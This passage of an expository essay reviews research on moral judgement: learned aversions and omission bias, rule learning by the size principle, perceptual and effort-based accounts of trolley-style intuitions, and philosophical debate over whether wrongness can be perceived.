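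Cushman extends the theory to omission bias. The brain's habit system promotes or inhibits particular actions, so punishment gives an action a negative value rather than giving inaction a positive one. A harmful omission therefore incurs no model-free penalty, and a person needs model-based evaluation to condemn it fully. In a brain-scanning study by Cushman and colleagues, stronger condemnation of harmful omissions was associated with more activity in areas involved in controlled thought, but stronger condemnation of harmful actions was not. Cushman's account competes with the explanation of omission bias based on causation, though both could be partly right.

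### Judging other people

Participants in trolley experiments judge what someone else does, so an aversion to doing something themselves can't affect their verdicts directly. Cushman and his colleague Ryan Miller suggest that people imagine performing the action themselves and condemn it if this triggers their own aversion, a process they call evaluative simulation.

Some of the evidence for the aversion comes from an experiment in which people pretended to do harm. They "shot" the experimenter in the face with a heavy metal replica of a gun, hit a plastic pipe inside a trouser leg with a hammer, and smacked a baby doll against a table. The small blood vessels in their extremities narrowed, a sign of aversion, even though they knew nobody would be hurt. Like the rats that had eaten their fill, they still responded to the action when its usual outcome was absent.

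The response was weaker when people only watched someone else do these things, and was then no stronger than when they performed similar but harmless movements themselves. Cushman takes this as evidence that people react to the action itself, since imagining an injury should upset a watcher just as much. But this is a slight problem for evaluative simulation, because if watching someone swing the hammer doesn't trigger the aversion, reading about someone pushing a stranger might not either. Perhaps people simulate an action only when they have to judge it.

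Miller, Cushman and Ivar Hannikainen also asked people how upset they would feel about unpleasant actions that cause no harm, such as stabbing a fellow actor in the neck with a stage knife, and about harm without such an action, such as watching a football player break his leg. People who disliked the actions more were also more opposed to sacrificing one person to save several, even when they answered the two sets of questions two years apart. Their dislike of the harmful outcomes predicted little or none of this opposition.

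The two-year gap makes it unlikely that people were just trying to be consistent, but the result is still a correlation. Ayars points out that people who care strongly about a rule against harming others might both condemn sacrifices and recoil from a stage knife because of that rule.

### When nobody else is involved

If the means/side-effect distinction comes from the way people select sub-goals, it should appear whenever a sub-goal is unpleasant, even when morality is not involved. Cushman gives the example of smearing animal faeces on oneself to deter a hungry wolf. A suitable comparison would be escaping from the wolf through a ditch full of faeces. The person survives and gets filthy in both cases, but getting filthy is a means of survival only in the first.

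More reluctance in the first case would be hard to explain by inference about other people's intentions, because there is nobody to judge. A moral rule against harming people as a means wouldn't explain it either. The prediction is therefore one of the few that clearly separate Cushman's theory from its rivals.

His evidence is his own preliminary, unpublished data, which he says show the distinction in purely self-interested choices. He adds that the question needs further research. Without the stories and figures, we can't tell whether the cases were well matched. For instance, smearing something on by hand might seem more disgusting than crawling through it, whatever the purpose.

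### Is an aversion enough for a moral judgement?

People dislike many things without thinking them wrong. Ayars imagines Sam, who is drinking coffee in his favourite café when an armed robber threatens the customers. Sam may find cafés unbearable from then on, but he is unlikely to disapprove of people who go to them. Ayars also doubts that the participants who smacked the doll against the table thought they had done anything immoral.

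Ayars suggests that an aversion to doing something becomes a judgement that it is wrong when we recognise that the action breaks a moral rule. Some experimental evidence supports a role for rules. In *Moral Dilemmas and Moral Rules*, Nichols and Mallon (2006) found a similar difference between the two kinds of trolley case when they rewrote the dilemmas to minimise their emotional force. Their participants also distinguished breaking a moral rule from doing something wrong all things considered.

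Rules and aversions could work together, with an aversion making a breach of a rule feel more serious. Ayars considers this possibility compatible with Cushman's theory, but it removes much of the theory's appeal, which was that it seemed to explain complicated moral distinctions using only simple learning mechanisms that humans share with rats.

### Do people with different experiences judge differently?

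If verdicts on Footbridge come from past rewards and punishments, people with different pasts should give different verdicts. Ayars thinks they probably don't. Boys use and watch more violence than girls, yet in an online study of 8,778 people men were slightly more willing than women to accept sacrifices in cases like Footbridge. The broad agreement about the push across countries and levels of education also supports Ayars's view, and one study found that even three-year-olds condemn the push.

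The update rule suggests a partial reply. In the example, the value is about −8.9 after 10 bad pushes and about −9.9 after 20, and further pushes hardly change it. A boy who has pushed 50 children and a girl who has pushed 15 could therefore end up with almost the same aversion, as long as the results were about equally bad. A child whose pushing usually got him what he wanted should still feel differently, so comparing children whose pushing had different results would be a better test than comparing the sexes.

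Cushman also predicts that people will condemn pushing someone with the hands more than pushing him with the buttocks, because using the hands is a more typical way to hurt people. Ayars replies that the buttocks scenario is funny, which might by itself soften the verdict. She also notes that people condemned pushing with a pole as much as pushing by hand, although few of them can have had much experience of poles. Cushman could say that the stored value covers personal force in general, but that would make his prediction about typicality less clear.

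Experience in the laboratory changes people's moral choices. In the preprint *Consequentialist Learning Shapes Reliance on Moral Rules versus Cost-Benefit Reasoning*, 2,328 participants across four experiments faced a series of dilemmas and saw the outcome of each choice. Over 13 choices, they shifted towards whichever had worked better, following rules or weighing costs and benefits. The shift carried over to donations of real money.

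*Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* (Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, 2025) tested which kind of learning was responsible. Participants imagined working for a railway company as a runaway wagon full of explosives and pathogens approached. They could send it towards a reservoir, where it might give about 100 people a disease with a 2% death rate, or onto a closed track, where it might kill a colleague. Choosing the reservoir followed the rules, but choosing the closed track meant fewer expected deaths. On 30% of trials, a system error sent the wagon the wrong way.

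Suppose a participant chooses the closed track, an error sends the wagon to the reservoir, and nobody gets hurt. A model-free learner will be more likely to choose the closed track again, because the choice ended well. A model-based learner will be more likely to choose the reservoir, because it turned out to be safe.

The 130 participants each made 125 decisions. When the wagon had gone where they sent it, they repeated their choice 90.2% of the time after a good outcome and 87.0% after a bad one. When an error had sent it elsewhere, the figures were 88.6% and 88.7%, as one might expect if the two kinds of learning had opposite effects. The statistical analysis found signs of both kinds, although the effects were small.

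This makes it more plausible that model-free learning affects moral choices. But the participants were learning which strategy to use, and neither option involved using anyone as a means, so the experiment doesn't show whether such learning explains the double-effect pattern.

### Why would side effects go unpunished?

Cushman's theory relies on the fact that "harm a person" has led to worse consequences in the past than "divert a trolley". The most serious problem for the theory is that turning the switch also harms a person, and the agent knows it. Ayars argues that the relevant comparison is between harming someone intentionally and doing something one knows will harm someone. The theory works only if the model-free system ignores foreseen side effects, or if foreseen harms have had milder consequences in the past than intended ones.

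It would be surprising if a model-free system gave foreseen side effects no value at all. Someone who reaches into a fire for food doesn't intend to touch the flames, but he still gets burned and needs to learn from it. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman themselves wrote that aversion can attach to actions defined by their foreseen consequences. In their study, people who disliked harmless but violent-looking actions tended to be slightly less willing to turn the switch, though this result was marginal.

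Cushman and Adam Morris have shown that people can store values for goals as well as for particular movements. In one experiment, participants chose between numbers, and choosing either 1 or 3 usually led to blue. When choosing 1 unexpectedly led to green and a large reward, they became more likely to choose 3 the next time. Participants had apparently attached the reward to the goal of getting to blue. But they both aimed for blue and expected it, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have ignored a result they expected but weren't aiming for.

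The other possibility is that foreseen harm has had milder consequences. Ayars finds this implausible too, because foreseen harm hurts the victim just as much, and adults rarely excuse it. A child who pulls a toy from a crowded shelf, knowing that everything else will fall, can expect to get into trouble. Side effects that a much greater good justifies, as in Switch, are rare in childhood.

This may be too quick. The child at the shelf can claim it was an accident, and a parent may half believe him. If foreseen harm brought even slightly less punishment on average, the small difference in aversion that resulted could be enough, because the effect the theory has to explain is also small. Researchers could record families to find out whether parents are more lenient in such cases.

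### Learning a rule from narrow examples

Nichols thinks reinforcement learning accounts leave out an obvious difference between children and rats: adults can tell children the rules. But adults seldom explain exactly how far a rule extends. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue that people infer a rule's scope from examples, using a statistical principle that also seems to play a part in learning words.

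May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates the size principle with a friend who secretly picks a die with between 6 and 10 sides, rolls it 12 times and gets a number below 6 every time. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but the six-sided die is the best guess because it is about 460 times as likely to do so as the ten-sided die.

The same reasoning applies to rules. Suppose that a narrow rule forbids 10 kinds of act, and a wide rule forbids those 10 and 10 more. A child sees four violations, all of which fit both rules. If each example is a random draw from the acts that the rule forbids, the probability of those four examples is:

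- under the narrow rule, (1/10)⁴, or 1 in 10,000;
- under the wide rule, (1/20)⁴, or 1 in 160,000.

The examples are therefore 16 times as likely under the narrow rule as under the other. If the child considered the two rules equally likely at first, she should now be about 94% confident in the narrow one.

Nichols applies this to several moral distinctions, including the one between intended and foreseen harm. Making a classmate cry to create a diversion breaks a rule against intentionally making people cry. Setting off a fire alarm, knowing it will make her cry, breaks only a wider rule that also covers foreseen effects. A child whose examples all involve intended harm has good reason to infer the narrower rule.

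In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) discuss an earlier finding that participants inferred a narrow rule from one example of someone intentionally causing an outcome. They took the rule to prohibit producing the outcome intentionally but not merely allowing it. In the calculation above, one example would favour the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people expect a new rule to be narrow because they have already noticed that most rules are. Someone who thought a narrow rule nine times as likely from the start would favour it by 18 to 1 after a single example.

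The calculation depends on how the examples were chosen. If parents mention whatever misbehaviour they happen to catch, and deliberate harm is easier to catch, the lack of other examples is much weaker evidence for the narrow rule. A single clear counterexample would also rule out that rule, and the child at the crowded shelf seems to provide one. May observes that many everyday wrongs are omissions or foreseeable side effects, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, and that a theory of moral learning has to explain the rules against these too.

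Mixed evidence of this kind might explain why the double-effect pattern is so weak. People would be unsure how far the rule against harm extends, so they would condemn foreseen harm almost as much as intended harm. It would also explain why they can't justify the distinction, because they could state the rule but wouldn't know how they came to interpret it. The size principle doesn't explain the effect of personal force, which a learned aversion explains better. May thinks that instruction and reinforcement probably both contribute, since parents tell children not to lie but let them learn from experience which white lies people tolerate.

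### Which of these accounts is inferential?

On Nichols's account, people infer the rule. Their conclusions depend on the content of the examples and on background beliefs about where the examples came from and what rules are usually like. None of this has to be conscious. In Cushman's theory, a bad result just lowers the value stored for the action, whatever the person believes about why it happened.

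Whether people learn a rule or an aversion, applying it to Footbridge still takes some inference. People usually know their own plans, but to judge someone else they first have to infer that harming the man is part of that person's plan. So in Cushman's theory the moral evaluation is non-inferential, but representing another person's action still requires inference. The theory is therefore compatible with the evidence that people infer intentions.

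The two accounts also predict different responses to new information. Suppose an experimenter teaches participants an invented rule using four examples of deliberate harm, then explains that she picked only deliberate cases because they were easier to describe. If participants had inferred a narrow rule from the examples, they should immediately become less sure of it. If they had instead learned an aversion through punishment, it should change little until they had new experiences.

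## Does vision supply the causes, roles and harms that moral judgement uses?

Whether people condemn a push because of a rule, an inference or an aversion, they first need to know that one person pushed another and that the second person got hurt. Readers learn this from a written description, but witnesses see it happen, and vision may establish these facts with little help from reasoning.

On this view, people judge some harms more harshly than others because those harms look more forceful or more clearly caused by someone.

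### Judging from a glance

De Freitas and Hafri (2022), in *Moral Thin-Slicing*, report four studies in which people reliably spotted moral transgressions after seeing a scene for less than a tenth of a second. They conclude that observers quickly and independently extract two facts, who did something to whom and whether it was harmful, and then combine them. People sometimes fail to combine visual or spatial information in this way, for example when they are finding their bearings in an unfamiliar place.

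This is good evidence that a glance supplies roles and harm, but it doesn't show that a glance also supplies the moral judgement. A viewer who sees a picture of one person hitting another can work out after it vanishes that the hitter is presumably the wrongdoer. Background knowledge matters too, since someone who glimpses a person cutting into a body would judge it differently in an alley than in an operating theatre. De Freitas and Hafri claim only that the visual system helps to produce rapid judgements of typical social interactions. They accept that people sometimes deliberate about causes and harm, as in trolley problems, though they consider these problems contrived.

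In *MoralNet*, Lauer (2025) trained an image-recognition network on 2,941 pictures that people had labelled for moral content, to test whether visual features alone can predict human moral ratings. Accurate predictions would show that the pictures contain moral information, but not that human vision extracts it or that people use it when they judge.

### Changing how an event looks

Julian De Freitas and George Alvarez came closer to showing that an event's appearance affects moral judgement. In their animations, an ambiguous car collision ended with someone injured. People's moral judgements changed when irrelevant motion nearby made the collision look more causal, and slight changes in the timing of that motion altered the effect.

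The extra motion had nothing to do with the accident, so viewers had no reason to consider it. That makes a conscious inference unlikely and a perceptual explanation attractive. But the experiment concerned whether someone caused a harm, and a person can cause a harm equally whether it is a means or a side effect.

The doctrine of double effect concerns intention more directly, and the speed of a film can also influence judgements of intention. Eugene Caruso and colleagues showed people real footage of a shooting and of violent contact in American football. Viewers judged the act more intentional when they saw it in slow motion, apparently because the agent seemed to have had more time to act. Seeing the footage at normal speed as well reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it.

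The slow-motion bias seems to involve two steps. The film makes the action appear to last longer, and viewers conclude that the agent had time to form an intention. The first step may be perceptual, while the second depends on an assumption about how long it takes to decide something. The bias resembles a visual illusion in that it partly survives correction, but this could also happen because viewers know the film was slow and don't correct for it enough.

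### Cones, cylinders and fireballs

Real footage differs in too many ways to show which physical features matter to moral judgement. *Moral Kinematics* (Iliev, Sachdeva and Medin, 2012) used animations of an imaginary planet where Cylinders and Cones live among fireballs. Fireballs kill Cones but don't hurt Cylinders. In each clip, a Cylinder does something that leads to a Cone touching a fireball.

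The first experiment had eight clips. The Cylinder acted on either the Cone or the fireball, and each of these objects was either already moving or still. Twenty-two students compared every clip with the other seven. The table shows how often they judged each clip to be the worse of the two:

| The Cylinder acts on | Other object moving | Other object still |
|---|---|---|
| A moving Cone | 54% | 42% |
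| A still Cone | 62% | 70% |
| A moving fireball | 41% | 32% |
| A still fireball | 47% | 52% |

Students judged it worse to act on the Cone than on the fireball in 57% of the relevant comparisons. In 59%, they judged it worse to set a still object in motion than to redirect a moving one. Whether the other object was moving made no reliable difference overall.

Two of these clips resemble the trolley cases. In one, the Cylinder redirects a moving fireball towards a still Cone. This is like Switch, and students condemned it least often (32%). In the other, the Cylinder pushes a still Cone into the path of a moving fireball. This is like Footbridge, and students condemned it nearly twice as often (62%). But the Cylinder doesn't save anyone in either clip, so the Cone's death is neither a means to a rescue nor a side effect of one.

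So part of the difference between the standard trolley cases may have nothing to do with double effect. The minimal pairs in written stories also supported this. But the sample here is small, and the two percentages come from comparisons with all the other clips, so they don't directly measure how students judged this pair.

The second experiment showed 16 students 15 pairs of clips. Most pairs differed in only one physical feature, and 80% of the students' choices matched the researchers' predictions. The students usually thought worse of the Cylinder that travelled further before reaching the Cone (86%), stayed in contact with it longer (92%) or used more force (76%).

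Contact mattered too, but less than motion when the two conflicted. In one clip, a Cylinder moved out of the way of a Cone, which then ran into a fireball. In another, a Cone bounced off a motionless Cylinder into a fireball. Although the Cylinder and Cone touched only in the second clip, 81% of students thought the Cylinder that moved away had behaved worse.

Iliev and colleagues suggest that people treat contact mainly as a sign that the agent has passed motion on to the victim. They also suggest that Greene and colleagues may have found no difference between pushing a man by hand and pushing him with a pole because people regard the pole as part of the person using it, much as they would regard a shoe as part of the person kicking a ball.

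Viewers seem to care about the agent's effort, so direct judgements of visible features such as distance and speed may not fully explain these findings. Most of the students (84%) thought it worse to push a Cone uphill than along flat ground. A slope doesn't make the push any longer or faster, so it probably matters because pushing uphill is harder.

### Effort as a clue to what the agent wants

In *Moral dynamics*, Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021) argue that before viewers make a moral judgement, they use their intuitive understanding of physics and of other minds to infer what the agent wanted and what role the action played in the outcome. In an earlier draft, Sosa and colleagues contrast this idea with work by Iliev, De Freitas and Alvarez, Caruso and colleagues, and Nagel and Waldmann, all of which they interpret as proposing a direct link between visual features and moral judgement.

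The model assumes that people expect others to act only when the benefit is worth the cost:

U = R − C

U is how worthwhile the action is for the agent, R is the reward the agent gets from the result, and C is the cost of acting, which the model equates with physical effort. An agent who willingly makes an effort of 6 to harm someone must value the harm at more than 6. An observer who can't see R can therefore estimate it from C. The model then makes condemnation proportional to that estimate:

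condemnation ∝ estimated reward from the harm ∝ c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T

Each c is the effort the agent puts into the harm at one moment, and T is the number of moments. Suppose one agent pushes a victim with a force of 2 for three moments and another pushes with the same force for only one. The totals are 6 and 2, so observers should condemn the first agent three times as strongly. If the first agent also ran around in circles beforehand, the total would still be 6, because the running did not help cause the harm. Under a model that counted distance travelled, the running would make the action worse.

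The published version also includes the agent's causal role. An agent who shoves a victim already heading for a fireball makes an effort but changes little, since the victim would have died anyway. To judge the agent's causal role, viewers have to see what happened and also imagine what would have happened without the agent.

#### How well does the model fit?

In the first experiment, 46 people made 11 of the comparisons used by Iliev and colleagues. In 79% of their choices, they judged that the agent that had made more effort, according to the model, had behaved worse. For one pair, the result clearly contradicted the model, as 74% chose the agent that had made less effort. The original students had judged this pair similarly.

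In the second experiment, 42 people rated the agent's effort in 17 clips, and 41 others rated how bad its behaviour was. The third used 20 clips and 209 people after exclusions, with separate groups rating effort, causal role, badness and responsibility. The table shows how closely several measures correlated with the average moral ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Measure | Badness, second experiment | Badness, third experiment | Responsibility, third experiment |
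|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, as other people rated it | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Effort, as the physics model calculated it | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Whether the agent moved at all | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Causal role, as other people rated it | not measured | 0.22 | 0.62 |

Sosa and colleagues also tested a cue-based model, which predicted moral ratings from eight visible features, including distance, duration, motion and collisions. In the second experiment, it matched the average ratings more closely than a model using effort and causal role (0.97 against 0.91). A model with more features can fit better just because it has more to adjust, so the researchers also tested how well each model predicted ratings it had not been fitted to, and found no clear difference. When they modelled each of the 41 people separately, the cue-based model did best for 18 and a model that included effort did best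 for 20.

The third experiment favoured effort more clearly. A model including effort did best for 38 of the 52 people who rated badness, and the cue-based model did best for 6. Of the 55 people who rated responsibility, a model including effort did best for 37 and the cue-based model for 8. These individual results are probably the fairest comparison, because the whole-group analysis put the cue-based model at a disadvantage. It allowed the weight on effort to vary from person to person but used the same weights on the visual features for everyone.

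The inferential account therefore has better evidence overall, but that evidence is weaker than the high correlations suggest. The account's best predictor of how bad people judged an action to be was other people's ratings of effort. Although the effort calculated by the physics model correlated at about 0.9 with those ratings, it predicted badness less well than whether the agent moved at all. The ratings must therefore contain something else that matters for moral judgement.

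Disapproval might have influenced the effort ratings. A viewer who has just watched an agent kill someone may think the agent tried harder than if the same push had been harmless. Cushman and Young used harmless stories to rule out a similar influence on judgements of intention. Researchers could do the same here by showing the same clips to people who have been told that fireballs are harmless. If these people's effort ratings still predicted how bad the original clips seemed to others, disapproval couldn't explain the result.

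A second change of background information would test the whole inferential theory. In Sosa and colleagues' design, the agents could see the fireballs but the victims could not. If people watched the same clips believing that the agents couldn't see the fireballs either, the visual features and the effort would stay the same, but the effort would no longer suggest that the agent wanted to do harm. Ratings should then be much milder if the inferential theory is right, and unchanged if visual features affect moral judgement directly.

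The ratings of causal role also fit poorly with the perceptual view. Causation has the best evidence of being perceptual, because adaptation to seen collisions is specific to a location on the retina. Yet these ratings were only weakly related to how bad the behaviour seemed (0.22). They were much more strongly related to responsibility, consistent with the earlier finding that causation affects punishment more than wrongness.

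#### Why effort might matter in Footbridge

The model also suggests why personal force seems to matter mainly when the harm is a means: only effort spent on the harm counts. Inference about intentions didn't explain this by itself. When Frank pushes a man into the boxcar's path, all his effort goes into putting the man there. Joe, who knocks a man off the narrow footbridge as he runs past, puts his effort into reaching the switch. Evan, who drops a man from the footbridge with a lever, uses the man as a means but presumably with less effort than Frank.

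However, in the model, effort is evidence that the agent values the harm, but Frank is trying to save five people. His effort could just as well show how much he cares about them. To apply the model to trolley cases, researchers would have to replace the desire to harm with something like a willingness to harm, and work out how much of the effort an observer attributes to each outcome.

They could also give Evan a stiff lever that takes all his strength to pull. If observers respond to effort, they should judge him about as harshly as Frank. If they respond to personal force, the stiff lever should make little difference, because Evan's muscles still don't deliver the force that hits the victim.

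### From films to written stories

These studies mostly used pictures and films, but according to *Moral Thin-Slicing* (2024), the journal version of De Freitas and Hafri's work, almost all research on the psychology of moral judgement has used verbal descriptions. Sosa and colleagues compare this to studying how people understand moving objects by giving them a physics problem on paper instead of throwing them a ball. The written problem may not engage the relevant perceptual processes at all.

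Iliev and colleagues tested whether their findings also held for written stories. They gave 120 students four stories, about a zoo manager, the manager of a biohazard laboratory, a railway station manager and an army officer. Each could save five subordinates by sacrificing one, and acted either on the victim or on the threat. The victim was either moving or still. When the victim was still, 68% of students thought it worse to act on the victim than on the threat.

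Motion also affected the students' judgements when they only read about it in stories. When the agent acted on the victim, 61% of them thought the action was worse if the victim had been still than if he had already been moving. When the agent acted on the threat, the victim's motion made no difference.

This result can support either side. Reading about motion may make people picture it, and the mental image may affect their judgement as a film would. Or people may reason about causes the same way whether they see an event or read about it. But if reasoning can produce the effect in readers, it could also produce it in viewers, so the animated clips are weaker evidence for perception than they seem.

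Because the stories stated what the agent intended, Iliev and colleagues doubt that inferences about mental states can fully explain the effects of motion and contact. They may underestimate how much is left for a reader to infer. A reader who is told that the agent intended to save the five still doesn't know how reluctant he was to sacrifice the one, and Sosa and colleagues' viewers seem to infer this sort of thing from effort.

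Social roles had a much stronger influence than motion. Students judged the army officer's decision less bad in 86% of the comparisons that included it. When the army story was used in the usual trolley comparison, judgements of acting on the victim and acting on the threat did not differ significantly. People presumably expect officers to risk soldiers' lives but don't expect laboratory managers to sacrifice research assistants. A theory based only on physical features would not account for the effect of these roles.

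#### Do readers picture the harm?

In three experiments, Elinor Amit and Joshua Greene tested the role of mental images in moral judgement. People who did relatively well on visual memory tasks were more opposed to sacrificing one person to save several. Interfering with people's visual thinking made them less opposed to such sacrifices than interfering with their verbal thinking. People tended to report picturing the harm to the one person more than the rescue of the others.

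This is the most direct evidence that something like vision affects judgements of written dilemmas. The interference experiment is especially useful because both groups had a second task. If the two tasks were equally hard, distraction alone can't easily explain the difference.

But people can disapprove of a sacrifice without distinguishing between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. Vividly picturing the victim might strengthen someone's objections in both boat cases, where the passenger drowns in the same way, without widening the gap between them. An experimenter would need to test whether visual interference shrinks that gap in matched pairs such as the boat cases. If interference made both actions more acceptable without shrinking the gap, mental images would explain some of people's opposition to harm but not the double-effect pattern.

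Iliev and colleagues also had their students draw a diagram of each story before judging it. No pattern in the drawings matched the differences between the stories or the students' later judgements. This counts slightly against the imagery hypothesis. But a schematic sketch is a poor record of what someone imagined, since a student might vividly picture a man being crushed and then draw a circle and an arrow.

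Readers could also imagine performing the action instead of watching it, as in evaluative simulation. Feelings about the victim may matter too. When Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) varied how averse people were to an action and how much suffering they expected it to cause, each had a large independent effect on moral judgement.

If readers imagine performing the action, a story about pushing could affect them through a sense of what pushing feels like, without a visual image. Visual interference could help to distinguish these two possibilities, because it should weaken a visual image of the push more than a sense of how it feels.

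### What a film leaves out

Vision probably supplies some of the features that affect moral judgement. Collisions can look causal, people can tell from a glimpse who is doing something to whom, and contact is often visible. Whether people see force is less certain. They may see how violently someone moves, but the uphill push suggests that they also use what they know about weight and slopes.

Even for these features, vision isn't always enough. Iliev and colleagues describe a hammer that hits a watch and breaks its crystal. Most people would call the hammer the cause. If they learn that this happened in a factory that routinely tests watches with hammers, they are more likely to blame a weak crystal, although the collision looks the same. Recognising harm can also take background knowledge, since viewers of the fireball clips had to learn that fireballs kill Cones.

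Motion isn't a perfect guide to action either. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagined someone forcing himself to keep still so that dust would settle and close an electrical circuit. He is acting, although a camera would show no movement. A visual system that treated movement as action would classify most cases correctly but get this one wrong. Treating movement as action may also contribute to omission bias.

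Vision doesn't always show whether a plan needs the harm. The same silent film could show either boat case, and Sosa and colleagues' model couldn't distinguish the two. The model counts only the effort that goes into the harm, so the observer must already know whether the pilot accelerated to gain speed or to get rid of his passenger.

The fireball studies couldn't test the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect, because nobody benefits from the victim's death. Studies using slow motion, brief glances or illusions of causality don't test it either. The perceptual account of the distinction therefore rests on visible features that often accompany harm as a means, such as contact and force. If those features explain people's judgements, the difference between Footbridge and Switch should be larger on film than in writing, and a film of the boat without any explanation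 should produce no double-effect pattern.

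## Can people perceive wrongness itself?

The philosopher Gilbert Harman imagined turning a corner and finding hoodlums setting fire to a cat. He thought anyone could see that this was wrong without having to work it out. Taken literally, this means people see the wrongness as well as the flames, and a bias in their judgement could be a bias in how the scene looks to them.

But people use the word "see" loosely. Väyrynen (2017), in *Doubts about Moral Perception*, gives the example of a physicist who says she sees a proton when she is looking at a vapour trail in a cloud chamber. The literal claim is that wrongness can be part of the content of a perceptual experience, which is how the experience represents the world. An experience of a red apple on a table is accurate only if a red apple is there. Likewise, Harman's experience would be accurate only if burning the cat was wrong.

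### The case for seeing it

Most people know a lot about right and wrong without studying moral philosophy. Sarah McGrath argues that much of this knowledge starts from particular cases. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception*, someone sees a father hug his child, judges that the hug is good, and later relies on that memory when asked about hugs in general. If people can see that a hug is good, perception easily explains where their moral reasoning starts.

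McGrath's own account doesn't require goodness to be visible, however. She thinks experience trains the perceptual system to detect morally relevant signs, such as the whimper of a kicked dog, and that this can justify a moral belief if the system tracks the moral facts reliably. Robert Audi's view is also weaker than it sounds. He suggests that people could see terrible injustice by watching soldiers shoot peaceful critics of the government, but as Väyrynen reads him, he means that they perceive the injustice by perceiving the facts that make the shooting unjust.

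Preston Werner has defended the claim that people can literally perceive wrongness, using a method that Susanna Siegel developed for perception in general. When someone learns to recognise pine trees, a wood starts to look different to them, although its colours and shapes haven't changed. Siegel asks what best explains the difference. If the best explanation is that they now see some of the trees as pines, then being a pine is part of the content of their experience.

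Werner compares two people who come across the same scene, one with ordinary emotional responses and one who lacks emotional empathy. Väyrynen adapts the comparison to the burning cat and calls the observers Norma and Alex. Both see the same flames, hear the same cries, attend to the same things and conclude that the act is bad. Norma feels revulsion, and the act immediately strikes her as bad. Alex feels no revulsion. He recognises the cat's distress from its behaviour and works out that the act is bad by applying a moral rule he has learned. Their experiences must feel very different, and a defender of moral perception can explain the difference by saying that only Norma perceives the badness.

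### A habit of inference

Väyrynen thinks Norma also makes an inference, but one so practised that she doesn't notice it. She sees what the hoodlums are doing and already believes that causing pointless suffering is wrong. Her moral beliefs have also shaped her emotions, so she feels revulsion as she makes the judgement, and it all seems like a single experience.

The physicist's case shows why the immediacy of a moral reaction is weak evidence that we perceive wrongness. After years of training, she can tell without reasoning that a proton has just gone by. Her reaction tracks protons reliably, she wouldn't easily have it without one, and it leads directly to a belief. Norma's reaction to cruelty has the same features. But these features don't show that the physicist's visual experience represents protons, because trained judgement would produce them too.

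Väyrynen also describes a winemaker who judges whether a wine is fine from the various qualities he tastes in it, and a connoisseur who says he can taste the fineness itself. The two may be equally good at recognising fine wine. Perhaps they differ only in how quickly they reach a verdict and how closely the pleasure of drinking accompanies it.

Pushing someone from a footbridge can strike people as wrong in much the same way whether they watch it, imagine it or read about it. Väyrynen can explain all these reactions by one ability that works on any kind of input. Defenders of moral perception can reply that they only claimed that some moral judgements are perceptual, but they then need another explanation for readers' reactions. That is a serious drawback here, because nearly all the evidence for the double-effect pattern comes from people who read stories.

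#### Does the contrast argument survive?

The contrast argument fails in this form. It requires perceived badness to be the best explanation of the difference between Norma and Alex, but the example already includes another explanation, since Norma feels revulsion and Alex doesn't. Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, notes that Werner accepts that his argument can't rule out an emotional explanation. Alex's perceptual system may also be just like Norma's, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so he might perceive the badness too and fail to respond to it.

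A better pair of observers would be hard to find. Suppose both are equally upset about the cat, but one thinks the fire was deliberate and the other thinks it was an accident. Their different beliefs could explain why only one of them has an experience of wrongdoing.

People may still perceive wrongness, since Väyrynen argues that his explanation is simpler, and a simpler explanation can be false. An after-effect like the one for launching would be much better evidence than intuitions about Norma and Alex, but Hutton reports that defenders of the literal claim have found no empirical support of this kind.

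Väyrynen's alternative is also rather broad. He calls Norma's step an inference "or some other type of transition in thought", and allows that it may be more like recognising a pattern. A learned aversion might fit that description. So his arguments count against perception, but they don't show whether the step is an unconscious inference or a learned aversion.

New information might separate those two. If Norma finds out that the cat was a film prop, any inference that burning it was wrong should disappear at once, but an aversion to burning furry things could linger. Similarly, people's blood vessels narrowed when they smacked a doll that they knew couldn't be hurt.

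#### How people check a moral appearance

Someone who doubts whether two lines are unequal will measure them or look more closely. Väyrynen points out that people who doubt their sense that an act is wrong usually imagine the situation from another point of view, or search for a relevant fact they may have overlooked. These checks make more sense if the judgement was inferred than if it was perceived.

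Moral impressions also seem to change with people's beliefs. Many people who come to think that eating meat is wrong begin to react differently when they see others eat it. Väyrynen admits that this evidence is anecdotal, and some cases point the other way. A person may still feel disgust at homosexual affection long after deciding that nothing is wrong with it. Väyrynen thinks such cases support neither side, because both sides use people's beliefs to explain ordinary moral experience, and here the disgust no longer matches those beliefs. The disgust would be easier to explain as a learned reaction than by either side's account.

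Another objection to moral perception is that wrongness doesn't look like anything in particular. Justin McBrayer replies that danger doesn't either. A rattlesnake and a loaded gun look nothing alike, but people can apparently tell by looking that both are dangerous.

McBrayer's reply may work for the burning cat, but it helps less with double effect. The two boat cases look identical, so if a viewer saw wrongness only in the means version, her experience would have to depend on what she had been told about the passenger's weight. Cognitive penetration might make that possible, but the wrongness she saw would still depend on an inference about the pilot's plan. Even literal moral perception therefore wouldn't make the double-effect pattern purely perceptual.

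### Attention to what matters

Werner has since helped develop a more modest view. Vance and Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, propose that perception tends to direct people's attention to features that matter morally, and that changing what people attend to can change their judgements. These features can be ordinary, such as a person wincing in pain, so the view doesn't require people to perceive wrongness itself.

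The philosopher Lawrence Blum gives an example. John and Joan are sitting on a subway train, and a woman with two full shopping bags is standing nearby. John is vaguely aware of her, but Joan notices that she is uncomfortable. Joan is more likely to offer her seat, even if she and John have the same moral principles.

Some of the evidence comes from binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different picture and the viewer sees them alternately. Anderson and colleagues showed people neutral faces with captions such as "threw a chair at his classmate" or "passed a man on the street". They then presented the faces without the captions, one to each eye. Faces that had appeared with bad behaviour stayed in people's awareness for longer. Many of the captions described lying, stealing or violence, but the researchers didn't separate immoral behaviour from behaviour that was only unpleasant.

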